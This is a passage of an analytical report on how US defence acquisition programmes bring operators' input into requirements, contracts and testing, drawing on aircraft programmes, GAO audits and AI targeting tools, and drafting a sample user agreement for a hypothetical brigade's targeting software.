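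On the B-2, about 20 officers from the bomber command worked with the manufacturer's engineers. After a structural fault forced a redesign of the wing, the officers helped the engineers see that the aircraft could do without a compartment for a third crew member, which saved weight. The first flight slipped by 18 months, a modest delay for such a large change. Once the design was final, the programme limited the officers to formal technical meetings, because people who know an aircraft well can always think of ways to improve it.

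The F-22 took 57 per cent longer to develop than planned and cost nearly 50 per cent more, and the Air Force got 195 aircraft instead of 648. Kunz and colleagues attribute part of this to the gap in operational knowledge. That is plausible, but their comparison with the Super Hornet is rough, because the Super Hornet improved an existing aircraft and reused its radar, while the F-22 needed a new airframe, engines and type of radar all at once. The thesis also treats the F-22's reduced order as a sign of failure and the B-2 as a model, although the Air Force had planned 132 B-2s and bought 21, largely because the Cold War ended.

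The users of the F-111 and the F-22 also had a powerful representative, which was much of the problem. The Air Force's fighter command wanted the F-111 to fly 200 nautical miles at sea level at 1.2 times the speed of sound. Analysts found that flying this fast would barely improve the aircraft's chance of survival but would make it much heavier. The programme office never told the command, which had refused to consider any analysis that might alter a requirement. In flight tests, the aircraft managed 39 nautical miles. Decades later, the same command, under a new name, resisted the F-22 manager's request to relax some performance figures slightly.

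The operators' side had plenty of power in both programmes, but it needed somebody who understood both the mission and what each requirement would cost. Kunz and colleagues recommend roughly this in their thesis. They want more officers who have served in the front line and then trained in acquisition, with a career path in requirements, and they would recruit them from aviators who are about to leave because they are tired of deployments. But they also warn that someone who flew fighters ten years ago is a poor guide to how pilots fight today, and a long career ashore produces such people. Pairing a long-serving officer with current operators on short postings would partly solve this problem.

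The authors come from naval aviation and recommend that the other services copy a naval aviation speciality. They acknowledge that their focus and sources may have biased them. In one place they overstate their case, writing that only Navy and Marine acquisition officers have operational experience, although they also report that Army officers join the acquisition corps after six or seven years in other branches.

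### A pilot as product owner

The case for putting a serving operator in charge comes mainly from special operations. *Making the Defense Acquisition System More Warfighter-Centric* (Kwastel, 2025), a paper for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a mission-planning project for the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which flies the US Army's special operations helicopters. The pilots' old software lacked many functions they needed. They wanted a program that would calculate routes accurately on a map and work with the helicopter's onboard computer.

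Once the command had picked a vendor, one of the regiment's pilots took brief training and became what Kwastel calls the programme manager, though the job was closer to a product owner's. The pilot collected comments from the other pilots, settled disagreements between them and worked through the results with the vendor. The vendor delivered a usable version every quarter, and over time it improved the interface, added functions and addressed security weaknesses.

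A complaint is unlikely to get lost under this arrangement, because the person who hears it also decides what to do about it. The regiment was also a good place to try it, because its pilots share a trade and know one another's work, so one can speak for the rest with some confidence. A targeting officer from one brigade would know much less about how a brigade with different sensors, or in a different climate, used the same tool. Kwastel took the story from a webinar on software acquisition, and he gives no figures for planning errors or time saved.

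### Battle labs and engineers in the field

Kwastel also wants to bring back the Air Force's battle labs, small teams that found new uses for existing technology until they closed in 2007. Early in the war in Afghanistan, mountains blocked the radio signals of aircraft supporting ground troops, so a battle lab took a pod that fighters carried for training and fitted it with a satellite modem and radios. Kwastel would let the revived labs make small purchases themselves and give them a contracting office that could keep up with them.

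A lab like this is good at showing what is possible, but it may be less good at speaking for operators, because the people who join are skilled improvisers who enjoy awkward equipment. Even if they can work the brigade's tool after an afternoon's practice, a reservist who last saw it in the spring may not be able to. An experimental unit would represent operators better if it regularly gave its equipment to an ordinary unit and watched them use it.

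Kwastel's third proposal, taken from an unpublished paper by Air Force officers, is to post scientists and engineers to operational units in small detachments. Ukraine's drone battalions have workshops of ten to twelve soldiers, many of them engineers or technicians, who alter drones as the enemy changes tactics. In an American trial, Task Force 99, an Air Force unit in the Middle East, worked with people from industry to print, assemble and fly a drone in under 24 hours. Kwastel calls his proposed practices proven and ready to spread across the Pentagon. But he reports only a few successes, none with a comparison group, and no failures. The trial shows that the team could build a drone quickly, but not whether it was the drone a squadron most needed.

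Some postings have already begun. The US Marine Corps had six "digital transformation teams" in place by February 2026 and planned two more, according to FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines’ AI Strategy* (2026). Captain Christopher Clark, an AI lead at the service's headquarters, said the teams would write "potentially disposable code" for immediate problems and leave large systems to the programme offices. He also said the teams still lacked much of the workforce they need. Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers* reported that the Army is commissioning more civilians with a few years in technical jobs as lieutenants and captains, mostly for operational units. US Transportation Command went further during the Iran war by having specialists build tools beside its staff, according to Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens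 of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026).

Clark's division of labour weakens the operators' voice. A programmer in the brigade could write a small script this week that shows the time of each sighting next to the target. The targeting officers would stop complaining, the contractor would never hear of the problem, and every other brigade would still have it. Technical staff in units can speak for operators only if somebody makes them report each local repair, and the fault that prompted it, to the programme office.

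### When the representative is the wrong person

The most common problem is the representatives' rank. The Navy sent senior staff to the Aegis requirements meeting in the 1970s, and twenty years later the F-35's advisory group consisted of colonels and Navy captains. Senior officers can get answers from a programme office, but they rarely operate the system themselves, and the people who do may be reluctant to contradict them. Kunz and colleagues add that a need can change as it passes up through the ranks, usually because somebody misunderstands it. Occasionally an officer in the middle plays it down to avoid drawing attention to another programme that is doing badly.

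The F-35 group also shows that a panel can exist without doing much. Several countries were buying the aircraft, but only the three US services and Britain could vote at first. The weapons schools and test squadrons, whose members flew most, had no vote. The programme sometimes asked for their views "cold", with no preparation, and rarely checked with them afterwards what they had meant. The office later had its own team of current and former military aviators, but nobody had written down what the team was for, and managers seldom followed its advice. Testers found many of the resulting faults years later, when most were too expensive to fix. This is the strongest evidence in the thesis against treating current experience as enough.

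Enthusiasts are a less obvious problem because they are useful for spreading a tool. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built an AI agent with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division and then enlisted those officers to spread it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that the task force relies on trained "champions" to take such tools to other units. Champions are a sensible way to teach people, but they are a badly skewed sample of users, since someone who likes a tool learns its quirks and works around them without noticing. An operator like the McCain's helmsman would not have been picked as a champion. A deploying organisation can correct for this by choosing some representatives at random from the duty roster, and by asking people who have stopped using the tool why they stopped.

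Some users want incompatible things. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered the Air Force and the Navy to share the F-111. The Air Force's needs led to an aircraft of 75,000 pounds, while the Navy wanted to stay under 50,000 so that it could land on carriers. McNamara made the Navy accept 55,000. By 1965 the naval version weighed nearly 78,000 pounds fully equipped, and in 1968 the Navy got Congress to cancel it. Both services had told McNamara clearly from the start that a shared aircraft was unrealistic. Better representation would not have helped, because no compromise would have met both services' needs.

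Software makes it easier to give each group the display it wants. One brigade can sort targets by confidence and another by the age of the sighting. But each extra setting is one more that a transferred officer can get wrong, and the underlying model needs separate training or rules to treat a doubtful shape as a truck for one user and ignore it for another. Somebody has to decide which group gives way, so a panel should agree on how it will do this before its first serious dispute, and should record what the losing side said.

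AI also adds to what a representative must know. *Users Can't Be Afterthoughts in the Pentagon's AI Efforts*, a 2021 opinion piece in Defense One, argued that end users are the best judges of which data matter to a mission, how to label them and whether a model's output is useful. One of its two writers ran a company that sold AI, so she stood to gain from more such work, but the argument holds up. A requirements officer can write that the tool must recognise vehicles, but deciding whether a burnt-out truck under a tarpaulin should count as one takes someone who has watched a lot of drone video, and that person is usually junior.

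### People who never use the system

A representative of the operators doesn't necessarily speak for everyone the system can hurt. A Patriot crew that fears an incoming missile may want the computer to label a doubtful track as hostile sooner than the pilot of the tracked aircraft would like. The pilots who feared Patriot radars before 2003 were not the system's users, so a panel of Patriot crews would have left them out. Those pilots had commanders who could complain for them, but the passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down had nobody to do so.

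Much writing on military acquisition leaves such people out by definition. Kunz and colleagues count a programme as unacceptable when it badly fails the taxpayer or the warfighter. By that measure, a targeting tool that regularly mistook buses for troop carriers might still be acceptable if it arrived on time and its officers were pleased with it.

Patients are the easier case because a hospital knows who they are and can invite some to help decide what a triage model should treat as an emergency. They know things that clinicians don't, such as what a person goes through after being sent home and told to ring back. But patients are no better placed than doctors to spot an error like the one in the American model that measured illness by past spending. Patients' representatives would need regular figures on errors, broken down by group, and an analyst who works for them. Otherwise the hospital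 could say it had consulted patients when they had approved something they couldn't check.

The army can't invite civilians near a future battlefield, since nobody knows who they will be and many will live under an enemy government. It has to appoint a proxy, which could be a military lawyer, an officer who investigates civilian casualties, or an outside organisation that records them. Any of these would have the same weaknesses as the requirements officer, and the civilians would also be unable to correct a proxy who misrepresents their interests.

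A general seat on the panel would probably help civilians least, because operators would outnumber their substitute at every meeting. A narrower right seems more useful. The programme office could be required to tell the substitute how often the tool misidentifies civilian vehicles, and to reply in writing to any objection the substitute raises before the tool is fielded. Operators may object that this delays a tool that protects their lives. Sometimes it will, which is a reason to set a short deadline for the reply, but not to let one of the two groups at risk decide alone.

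### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army tried representation in the other direction, bringing developers' knowledge into the army. It created Detachment 201, a unit for technology executives who serve part-time in the Army Reserve as senior advisers and, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), work on targeted projects. The first four were Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. All four became lieutenant colonels without having served before. Three more executives joined a year later.

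The Army argues that it has hard technical problems and can't otherwise get advice from people this senior. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that the first group had spent time with units to learn what was going on. He said they then helped the Army post software developers to operational units, trace munitions supply chains and adapt self-driving technology for robots in the air and at sea. He defended the uniforms by saying that units respond differently to an adviser who wears one and can be sent to war. The Army has published few details of the work, so outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the advice made.

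Within weeks, on 1 July 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. In its letter, MeriTalk reported, the group pointed out that the executives had kept their industry jobs while their companies held or sought defence contracts, and that Palantir and its subsidiaries alone had received more than $1 billion. Federal law bars government employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The group feared that the executives might favour their own companies or use what they learned in uniform to help them.

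An Army spokesman told DefenseScoop in 2026 that members must stay out of any matter that affects their finances. They file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year. A lawyer reviews each task, and the law bars members from choosing vendors. Miller said that Sankar, for example, can't work on AI programmes as a reservist but has helped with managing talent.

If lawyers apply these rules strictly, they do much to prevent an executive from steering a contract to his own company. They do less to limit earlier influence. An adviser who persuades generals that they need more AI has helped the whole industry before any vendor submits a bid, and he may sincerely believe what he tells them. The rules also deny the Army much of what it wanted, because it recruited a leading figure in defence software and then kept him away from AI.

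Detachment 201 does not give operators a voice either, except by accident. Operators don't choose its members, who have no published duty to pass on what a unit tells them, and a captain may hesitate to tell a lieutenant colonel from a famous company that his idea won't work. Harper (2026) reported in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* that the US Navy's version combines ten founders and chief executives, drawn from about 300 applicants, with 15 existing reservists who work at technology companies. These reservists have the same conflict of interest, but they know both the Navy and how a software company decides what to build, so they could plausibly explain a sailor's complaint in terms a developer would act on.

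## Writing operator input into requirements and contracts

Even a well-chosen representative needs a document that obliges someone to address her input. On the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, what operators want can be recorded in five places: a statement of need, a user agreement, a list of planned work, a regular assessment of the software's value, and the contract, which is the only one that binds the company writing the code.

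### From a need to a contract

The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) requires a programme to start with a capability needs statement, a short account of what the software must let people do. The sponsor oversees the drafting, the programme manager checks that the statement is feasible, and the sponsor approves it before development begins. For the invented brigade's targeting tool, the statement should include the requirement that an officer be able to tell how old a sighting is. It need not specify whether the age appears as a number, a colour or a lower place in the ranking.

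The sponsor and the programme manager then write the user agreement, which settles how users will take part and who decides what. During development, the product owner and the programme office keep a backlog, a list of detailed user needs in order of priority. The backlog should also include defects that people find while using the software. The need to see the age of sightings might enter at number 14, below a security fix and above a new colour scheme for the map. Newer items can keep moving ahead of an old one for years, so a place on the backlog doesn't guarantee that an item will be delivered.

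At least once a year after fielding, the sponsor and the users carry out a value assessment. They judge whether the improvements came in time and were worth the money, and the officials in charge use the result to revise plans and budgets. But the instruction sets no consequence for a poor assessment. A favourable assessment can also hide a serious fault. For example, a tool that saves every officer an hour a day might score well even if it ranks old sightings above new ones.

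The programme manager's acquisition strategy covers the contract and has to allow for rapid design, testing and delivery. The company does not have to sign the user agreement. If that agreement promises users a new version every two weeks but the contract pays for one every quarter, the company has to deliver only one every quarter.

The pathway does give operators frequent chances to be heard. A first usable version must be in operation within a year of the first spending on development, and new versions must follow at least annually. The sponsor must also consider revising the needs statement at least as often as value assessments are done. An officer who missed the first draft would wait months for another chance, not the many years that the Patriot's users waited.

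### What a user agreement must assign

The instruction requires the agreement to secure continuous user involvement, commit the resources for it, and assign authority over decisions such as setting priorities and "tradeoffs of software features and cadence, user acceptances, and readiness for operational deployment."

Each decision needs an owner, but the owner need not be an operator. A sponsor and a programme manager could assign every decision to the programme manager and still comply. The instruction also sets no deadline for answering a user's request. In practice, it guarantees operators little more than consultation, and any stronger guarantee depends on how the two offices draft the agreement.

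The official guidance, DAU's *User Agreement (UA)*, describes a product owner who usually comes from the operational or requirements side and can change requirements "large and small". The agreement should specify who makes the go/no-go decision on each rollout and which sites receive new features first. Programmes should draw representatives from every group of users and may need separate money for users' time.

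One note in the guidance could undo much of this by letting the programme office fill the product owner's role itself if the users can't spare anyone. That is sensible when a programme would otherwise stall, but the office would then both set the priorities and judge whether it had met them. An agreement that allows this should specify when the role returns to the users.

DAU also quotes programmes that tried the approach. In an air and missile defence project, different users turned up each time at first, and planning became more predictable once the project had named representatives. An information screening project cut the average time to deliver something and collect feedback from three years to ten months. These are the programmes' own accounts on a page that recommends the practice, so they are some evidence that it can work, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

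### What the reforms changed

The reforms of 2025 and 2026 have so far not changed the wording on user agreements. In June 2026 DAU's *Software Acquisition* still listed a user agreement among the documents a programme needs before development. The end of JCIDS, the old requirements system, had little effect here because software on this pathway was already exempt from it.

More programmes should now have to write a user agreement. In 2025 Hegseth told every part of the Pentagon to make the Software Acquisition Pathway the "preferred pathway" for developing software, including the software in weapons, according to AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*. But the 2020 instruction describes the pathway as a way to acquire custom software, so an army that licenses a finished commercial product may never have to write a user agreement.

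The reforms have also made it less clear who decides on trade-offs. A user agreement may give a product owner authority over the same trade-offs that the November 2025 strategy lets programme managers make within set thresholds. Unless the agreement specifies whose decision prevails, the targeting officer could believe she had secured a feature that the programme manager was free to drop.

The Pentagon's policies for buying software may change soon. Vance (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software*, reported that a September 2026 Pentagon instruction makes continuous feedback one of seven principles for software and directs the under secretary for acquisition to revise those policies. Officials could use the revision to add a duty to respond to users, or to remove the user agreement as unnecessary paperwork.

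### Whether the pathway suits AI

The pathway was written for software in general. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tests it against two hypothetical programmes. One combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, much like the brigade's tool. The other uses aircraft data, weather and airspace rules to plan fuel-efficient flights, without any machine learning. Both programmes faced the same acquisition rules, so a problem that appeared only in the targeting programme was probably specific to AI.

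They took each programme through the planning phase and, for each of five concerns, asked whether the pathway instruction and its surrounding guidance told a programme team what to do. They rated coverage "explicit" if the documents contained a direct order, a named role, a trigger for a decision or required content. They rated it "partial" if the guidance was relevant but too vague for different teams to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

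| Concern | Rating for the targeting AI | What the targeting programme lacks | Why the flight planner manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Required records of where training data came from and how well people labelled it | Its data already have owners and update routines |
| Testing | Explicit | AI guidance inside the core testing rules, though it exists elsewhere | Ordinary software tests are enough |
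| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each version to its data and model | Ordinary version control is enough |
| Upkeep | Partial | Triggers for retraining or renewed approval | Ordinary maintenance is enough |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or checkpoint | Planners can check a route against known inputs |

The gap in human oversight matters most to operators. The Pentagon has published principles that cover accountability, limits on use and the ability to switch a system off. But Lugo and Davis found no point on the pathway at which a programme must show, before development begins, that an operator can overrule the AI. A team that knew the principles well could build this in, while another could field a targeting tool with no written limits on its use and no working override.

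One author, who has defence acquisition experience, assigned all the ratings, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed. The comparison also favours the flight planner because it has tidy data and transparent logic, and because the five concerns are ones that AI makes harder to address. Conventional software can defeat human oversight too, as the McCain's bridge controls did. The finding that the checkpoint is missing doesn't depend on the ratings, because anyone can verify it by reading the instruction.

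Lugo and Davis propose a branch of the pathway for AI, next to the existing ones for applications and for software embedded in weapons. Programmes on it would have to write:

- an annex on training and evaluation data;
- triggers for monitoring, retraining, going back to an earlier version and renewing approval;
- a record linking each release to its data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training;
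- the arrangements for human oversight.

They would also have officials consider lessons from earlier programmes at set review points.

These remedies would mostly produce better documents from the programme office. The study takes that office's point of view and does not include the user agreement among the main documents it matches to human oversight. An office could write a thorough oversight plan without asking a targeting officer whether she has time to overrule a ranking during an attack. Adding the plan to the user agreement would fix this without waiting for a new branch, because the sponsor must already sign that agreement before development starts.

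### What companies want from a contract

A company may resist if operators gain a say that it didn't account for in its price, but many AI firms seem to want contact with users. For his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Andrew Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, maturity, location and experience of selling to the Pentagon. He then interviewed some of the respondents about the reasons for their views. The survey asked about working with end users separately from working with the customer on the problem. This distinction is useful because the customer a company deals with is often a programme office.

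Bowne concluded that firms find the Pentagon an attractive customer despite the way it buys, but favour contracts that are collaborative, flexible, negotiated, iterative and quick to award over contracts with fixed requirements. A company may therefore value an army's offer of regular sessions with targeting officers. The study covers firms' preferences and doesn't test whether contact with users improved their products. Firms with no interest in defence work may also have been less willing to take part in the study.

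Bowne recommends wider use of other transaction agreements, which fall outside most federal purchasing rules. According to Vance, these are now a default for Pentagon software, along with commercial solutions openings, in which companies propose products to solve a stated problem. An army can use this freedom to negotiate sessions between programmers and operators every two weeks, but it can just as easily leave the operators out.

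### Where the written route breaks

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows how easily a user's need can be left out of requirements and contracts. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO chose the acquisitions for variety, so they illustrate problems but don't show how common those problems are.

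Vendors sometimes add AI that no requirement called for. GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a chatbot that officials had not asked for. Such additions can provide useful features quickly, but the buyer's contract may have no AI terms to protect it if costs rise or the model becomes less reliable. In the brigade's case, a routine update to the map software might add a button that suggests the next target. Without a requirement for the button, nobody would have agreed how to test it or asked the targeting officers whether they wanted it.

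In other cases, officials know what they need but can't get it into the contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. Officials used an existing contract because a new one would have missed key deadlines. Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that a new contract under the standard rules can take two years. But the existing contract didn't let FEMA require the vendor to test the planning features after the award, so users depended on the vendor's goodwill for later tests. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

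Maven is the real system most like the brigade's tool. It analyses imagery to find potential targets for people to assess. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries that iterative development needs. They are now adding measures of model performance to follow-on contracts to compare what vendors deliver with what users need.

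Maven's experience shows a risk in Bowne's advice, because a contract can be too flexible to enforce. To avoid this, a buyer can set in the contract how often the company delivers, how well the model must perform and how much time the company's staff spend with users. Individual features can stay on the backlog, where operators can reorder them without renegotiating the contract.

Users' knowledge can also be lost after they report it. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling. They also expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of this at the time, and FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months. Staff elsewhere in the country could have relied on the model without knowing about these concerns.

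In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the tool didn't improve enough on existing methods to justify its cost. Officials recorded no lessons from it, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. None of the four agencies had a policy that required staff to record lessons systematically. GAO recommended that each adopt one, and all four agreed.

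### Feedback while the requirement is still open

The software pathway lets users revise their needs as they go, but the drone or radar that feeds an AI tool may come through a slower procedure. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Department of War Acquisitions & the Integration of Requirement Readiness Levels*, Marines Mannino and Smith (2026) propose a way to bring operators' feedback into that procedure. They focus on the period between the decision to start maturing a technology and the decision to begin full development, when officials turn a general need into key performance parameters, the figures that a system must meet.

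The war in Ukraine is their example of what can go wrong when officials settle those figures too soon. Both armies relied on radio-controlled drones until jamming made them less effective. From mid-2024, Russian forces used drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. Meanwhile, the United States had moved its TOW anti-tank missile from wire to radio guidance. A requirement for radio guidance could have looked modern when officials wrote it but mistaken by the time soldiers received the weapon.

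Mannino and Smith's remedy, the Recurring Requirements Analytical Framework, would have operators, testers, acquisition staff and the programme office meet repeatedly, as a software team does at the end of each short cycle. They would compare the requirement with test results, new threats and reports from the field. They would also repeat the Pentagon's standard check on whether a need calls for different training, organisation, upkeep or facilities as well as new equipment. If the answers changed, the performance parameters would change too, and then the programme's cost and schedule targets.

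The idea came from a project with the Naval Special Warfare Development Group, which was considering whether a land-based drone could work at sea. The two Marines compared the manufacturer's data with the unit's needs, such as whether its existing craft could launch and recover the drone. They blame delays on old JCIDS procedures and poor communication between organisations. The drone's performance figures are secret, so outsiders can't check the analysis. The framework is also based on this one case, which didn't involve an AI system, and the thesis reports no trial in which using the framework shortened a delay.

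Mannino and Smith also cite a 2020 audit of US Special Operations Command by the Pentagon's inspector general. Six of the ten programmes audited had not verified that equipment met its key parameters before fielding it. Testers had checked only six of those programmes' 29 parameters. In one case, the only evidence was a contractor's message that the equipment "worked great". Mannino and Smith argue that a standing group of users and developers could have caught such problems earlier.

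The proposed review meeting might have helped, but programme managers had not followed the command's existing rules, and they could neglect a new meeting just as easily. The proposal would be stronger if a missed review had a consequence, such as blocking the next stage until operators had seen the requirement again. The brigade could use a simple version by reopening the tool's needs statement every quarter, without waiting for the annual value assessment.

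### A user agreement for the targeting tool

The core of an agreement for the brigade's tool could fit on two pages. In this draft, the sponsor and the programme manager sign for the first 26 weeks of development:

1. The brigade supplies 12 users for two hours a week, which comes to 624 hours. It picks four of them at random from the duty roster. A serving targeting officer works full time as product owner.
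2. In each two-week cycle, the 12 users spend 24 hours trying the latest version on recorded missions, 12 hours deciding how to label doubtful images and 12 hours discussing problems and priorities. If they supply fewer than 32 of these 48 hours, the sponsor finds replacements for the next cycle.
3. A user who makes a request describes the problem as well as any remedy she has in mind. Within 30 days the programme manager replies in writing, either accepting the request with a delivery date or refusing it with reasons.
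4. If a user reports that the tool could lead to an attack on the wrong people, the programme manager replies within three working days and says whether officers should stop using the affected function. The military lawyer who speaks for civilians has the same right to a reply.
5. If the programme manager misses a deadline, the request goes to the portfolio acquisition executive on the next working day.
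6. The user who reported a problem tries the repair before anyone marks the problem as solved.
7. The programme manager puts into the company's contract a new version every two weeks, company staff at the user sessions, testing after award, and notice before any new AI feature goes live.
8. In weeks 13 and 26, the sponsor and the users review the needs statement. The users' own ratings go unedited into the next value assessment.

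The agreement also needs to name who makes each decision.

| Decision | Who decides | What the other operators receive |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the backlog | Product owner | Consultation in every cycle |
| Dropping a feature to save time or money | Programme manager | Consultation, then written reasons |
| What the model should count as a military vehicle | Product owner, with the military lawyer's advice | Consultation, with a record of disagreements |
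| Accepting a new version | Product owner, with the consent of at least eight of the 12 users | Approval |
| Fielding the tool in the brigade | Brigade commander, after a trial in which officers can see the age of each sighting and overrule the ranking in time | A written answer to any objection |

The last row adds the checkpoint that Lugo and Davis could not find on the pathway. The sixth clause covers the case where the programmer adds timestamps but doesn't change the ranking. In that case, the officer would open the repaired version, find a fifty-minute-old sighting still near the top, and keep the complaint open.

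At 40 hours a week, 624 hours is about 16 weeks of one person's work. The product owner adds another 1,040 hours. This is a modest amount of time for a tool that helps choose targets, but the hours come from people who also stand watches and go on exercises. The brigade would probably miss the 32-hour minimum in some cycles, and the product owner should plan for that.

The fifth clause is the weakest because the sponsor and the programme manager belong to the same department, and neither is likely to take the other to court over a late reply. The deadline works only if the portfolio executive minds receiving many unanswered requests. Telling the whole brigade how many replies were late might help, and so might auditing what happened to the requests.

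### Whether users' requests inflate requirements

Programme managers have reason to worry about a document that allows 12 people to make requests every week. Users tend to want more functions, and each one takes time to build, test and teach. Powerful users can insist on a requirement that costs far more than it is worth, as happened with the F-111, and a product owner with authority over large requirements could do the same with software.

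If each of the 12 users makes one request a week, there will be 312 requests after 26 weeks. A team that finishes six items in every two-week cycle will complete 78 of them, or a quarter. The other 234 don't have to make the project larger, because the contract pays for a team of fixed size. A new item near the top of the backlog pushes others down. The project grows only if somebody adds money or time, or if the product owner finds it too hard to refuse people.

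The agreement can make it easier to refuse requests. Anyone who wants an item moved up should have to name one to move down. A request beyond the needs statement should go to the sponsor, who would have to approve the change and find the money for it. Writing 312 replies at 15 minutes each takes 78 hours. The product owner can reduce this by grouping similar requests, as long as everyone who made one sees the answer.

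Some requests take more work than they appear to in a backlog, especially changes to sensors or to a trained model. The team should batch small changes to the model so that one round of tests covers several. Users may also keep asking for one more figure on the screen until nobody can read the display quickly, as Matt Jaffe's managers feared with Aegis. Users should try the whole display under time pressure rather than vote on additions one at a time.

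Vendors also add features and costs, so keeping operators out would not keep a programme small. GSA's unrequested chatbot came from a vendor. Officials working on AI targeting for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle told GAO that they had received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, the fees would have come to more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles, and the Army turned the proposals down.

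## Checking whether operator input changes the product

A programme office can hold every user session its agreement requires, answer every request on time and still deliver the product it would have delivered without operators' input. To find out whether that input changed the product, an overseer has to trace it through the design, the test results and the decision to field. Testing is a sensible place to start, because testers have users try a working version and record what happens.

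### What GAO found in the test plans

The main public check is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit that ran from August 2023 to December 2025. The auditors compared the testing policies of the Pentagon and the three military departments with practices GAO had seen at leading companies. They checked whether policy gave testers a part in the programme manager's acquisition strategy, required repeated rounds of testing, provided access to the developer's digital models, and included a process for users to keep giving feedback during testing. They left out official guidance because it isn't binding.

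They then read the acquisition strategies and test plans of eight programmes: for the Air Force, the T-7A trainer and the F-22 and F-35 fighters; for the Army, the augmented-reality headset, the XM30 combat vehicle and the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft; and for the Navy, the Ford-class aircraft carrier and an amphibious landing craft.

What the rules required depended on the pathway.

| Pathway | User feedback during testing | Testing in repeated rounds |
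|---|---|---|
| Software | A user agreement, under acquisition policy rather than testing policy | Required |
| Urgent | Testing should generally include it | Required only for cybersecurity |
| Middle tier | No requirement | Required only for cybersecurity |
| Major capability | No requirement | Required only for cybersecurity |

Most of the planned investment is in the two pathways that do not require user feedback. The Pentagon planned to invest about $2.3 trillion in 79 major programmes and $44.5 billion in 20 middle-tier ones.

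The Air Force and Navy test plans did not explain how ongoing user feedback would support repeated testing. GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programmes had adopted the companies' practices. Officials from nearly half of the programmes said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy.

Eight programmes can't represent the whole Pentagon, but how GAO chose them makes the result more worrying. It favoured programmes that officials or documents had identified as possible users of modern design tools or testing methods, so this group should have done better than average.

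The reliance on documents is a more serious weakness, because a thin test plan doesn't prove that nobody listened to users. Navy testers told GAO that user feedback often comes out of operational tests, regardless of what the test plan contains. Officials who had worked on the middle tier said that reordering requirements when users asked was easier there than on the major pathway, according to GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024). The managers of the Army headset, one of the eight programmes, consulted soldiers constantly.

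The plan still matters because test findings have traditionally come late. The Pentagon has traditionally done its main operational test on the first units off the production line, when the design is expensive to change. Officials at the Air Force Test Center added that programmes historically did not see the findings until the final report was signed. If the brigade's targeting officers complained in March about the missing sighting times, the developer might not read about it until the summer.

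### Thirteen recommendations and one refusal

GAO made three recommendations to each of four recipients. In a thirteenth, it asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to write testers' early involvement into acquisition policy. The Pentagon agreed to the thirteenth and answered the other twelve as follows.

| Recipient | Give testers a part in acquisition strategies | Test in repeated rounds, with digital models | Put end-user agreements into test plans |
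|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-wide testing officials | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Partly agreed |
| Air Force | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Army | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Navy | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Refused |

The Navy refused because its policy already directs programmes to identify the tasks, measures and conditions for a test together with fleet operators, requirements officers, testers and the officials who control the money. GAO agreed that the policy includes this instruction but said it is not an end-user agreement, which would set out how users give input throughout testing.

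GAO's argument is stronger. Under the Navy's wording, a targeting officer could help decide that a trial should include night-time sightings and then never hear from the testers again, because she would have no right to discuss the results. The Navy could have fixed this with a paragraph or two, though the kind of agreement GAO wants would still not oblige anyone to change the product.

The other responses are weaker commitments than the table suggests. The Air Force agreed to all three recommendations but said of two that its existing policy was already sufficient, although GAO had reviewed that policy and found it inadequate. The head of the Pentagon's test office conceded that policy has no process for how and when to ask users for feedback, but the department wants to coordinate any such process with the services first. In June 2026 GAO also reported that the Pentagon had carried out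 almost none of the earlier recommendations on iterative development from three reports since 2022.

GAO did not assess the acquisition reform memo that Hegseth signed in November 2025, because it had sent the Pentagon its draft report that June. The memo calls for adaptable testing, which could give users more chances to give feedback. It also calls for less oversight of tests, which could leave fewer people to notice if users don't get those chances.

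### Scoring ten software programmes

Since test plans reveal so little, researchers could look for other traces of user involvement. *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) does this for ten Pentagon software programmes, most of them the Army's. The study, published in the proceedings of the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, concerns human factors, the discipline of fitting systems to the people who use them.

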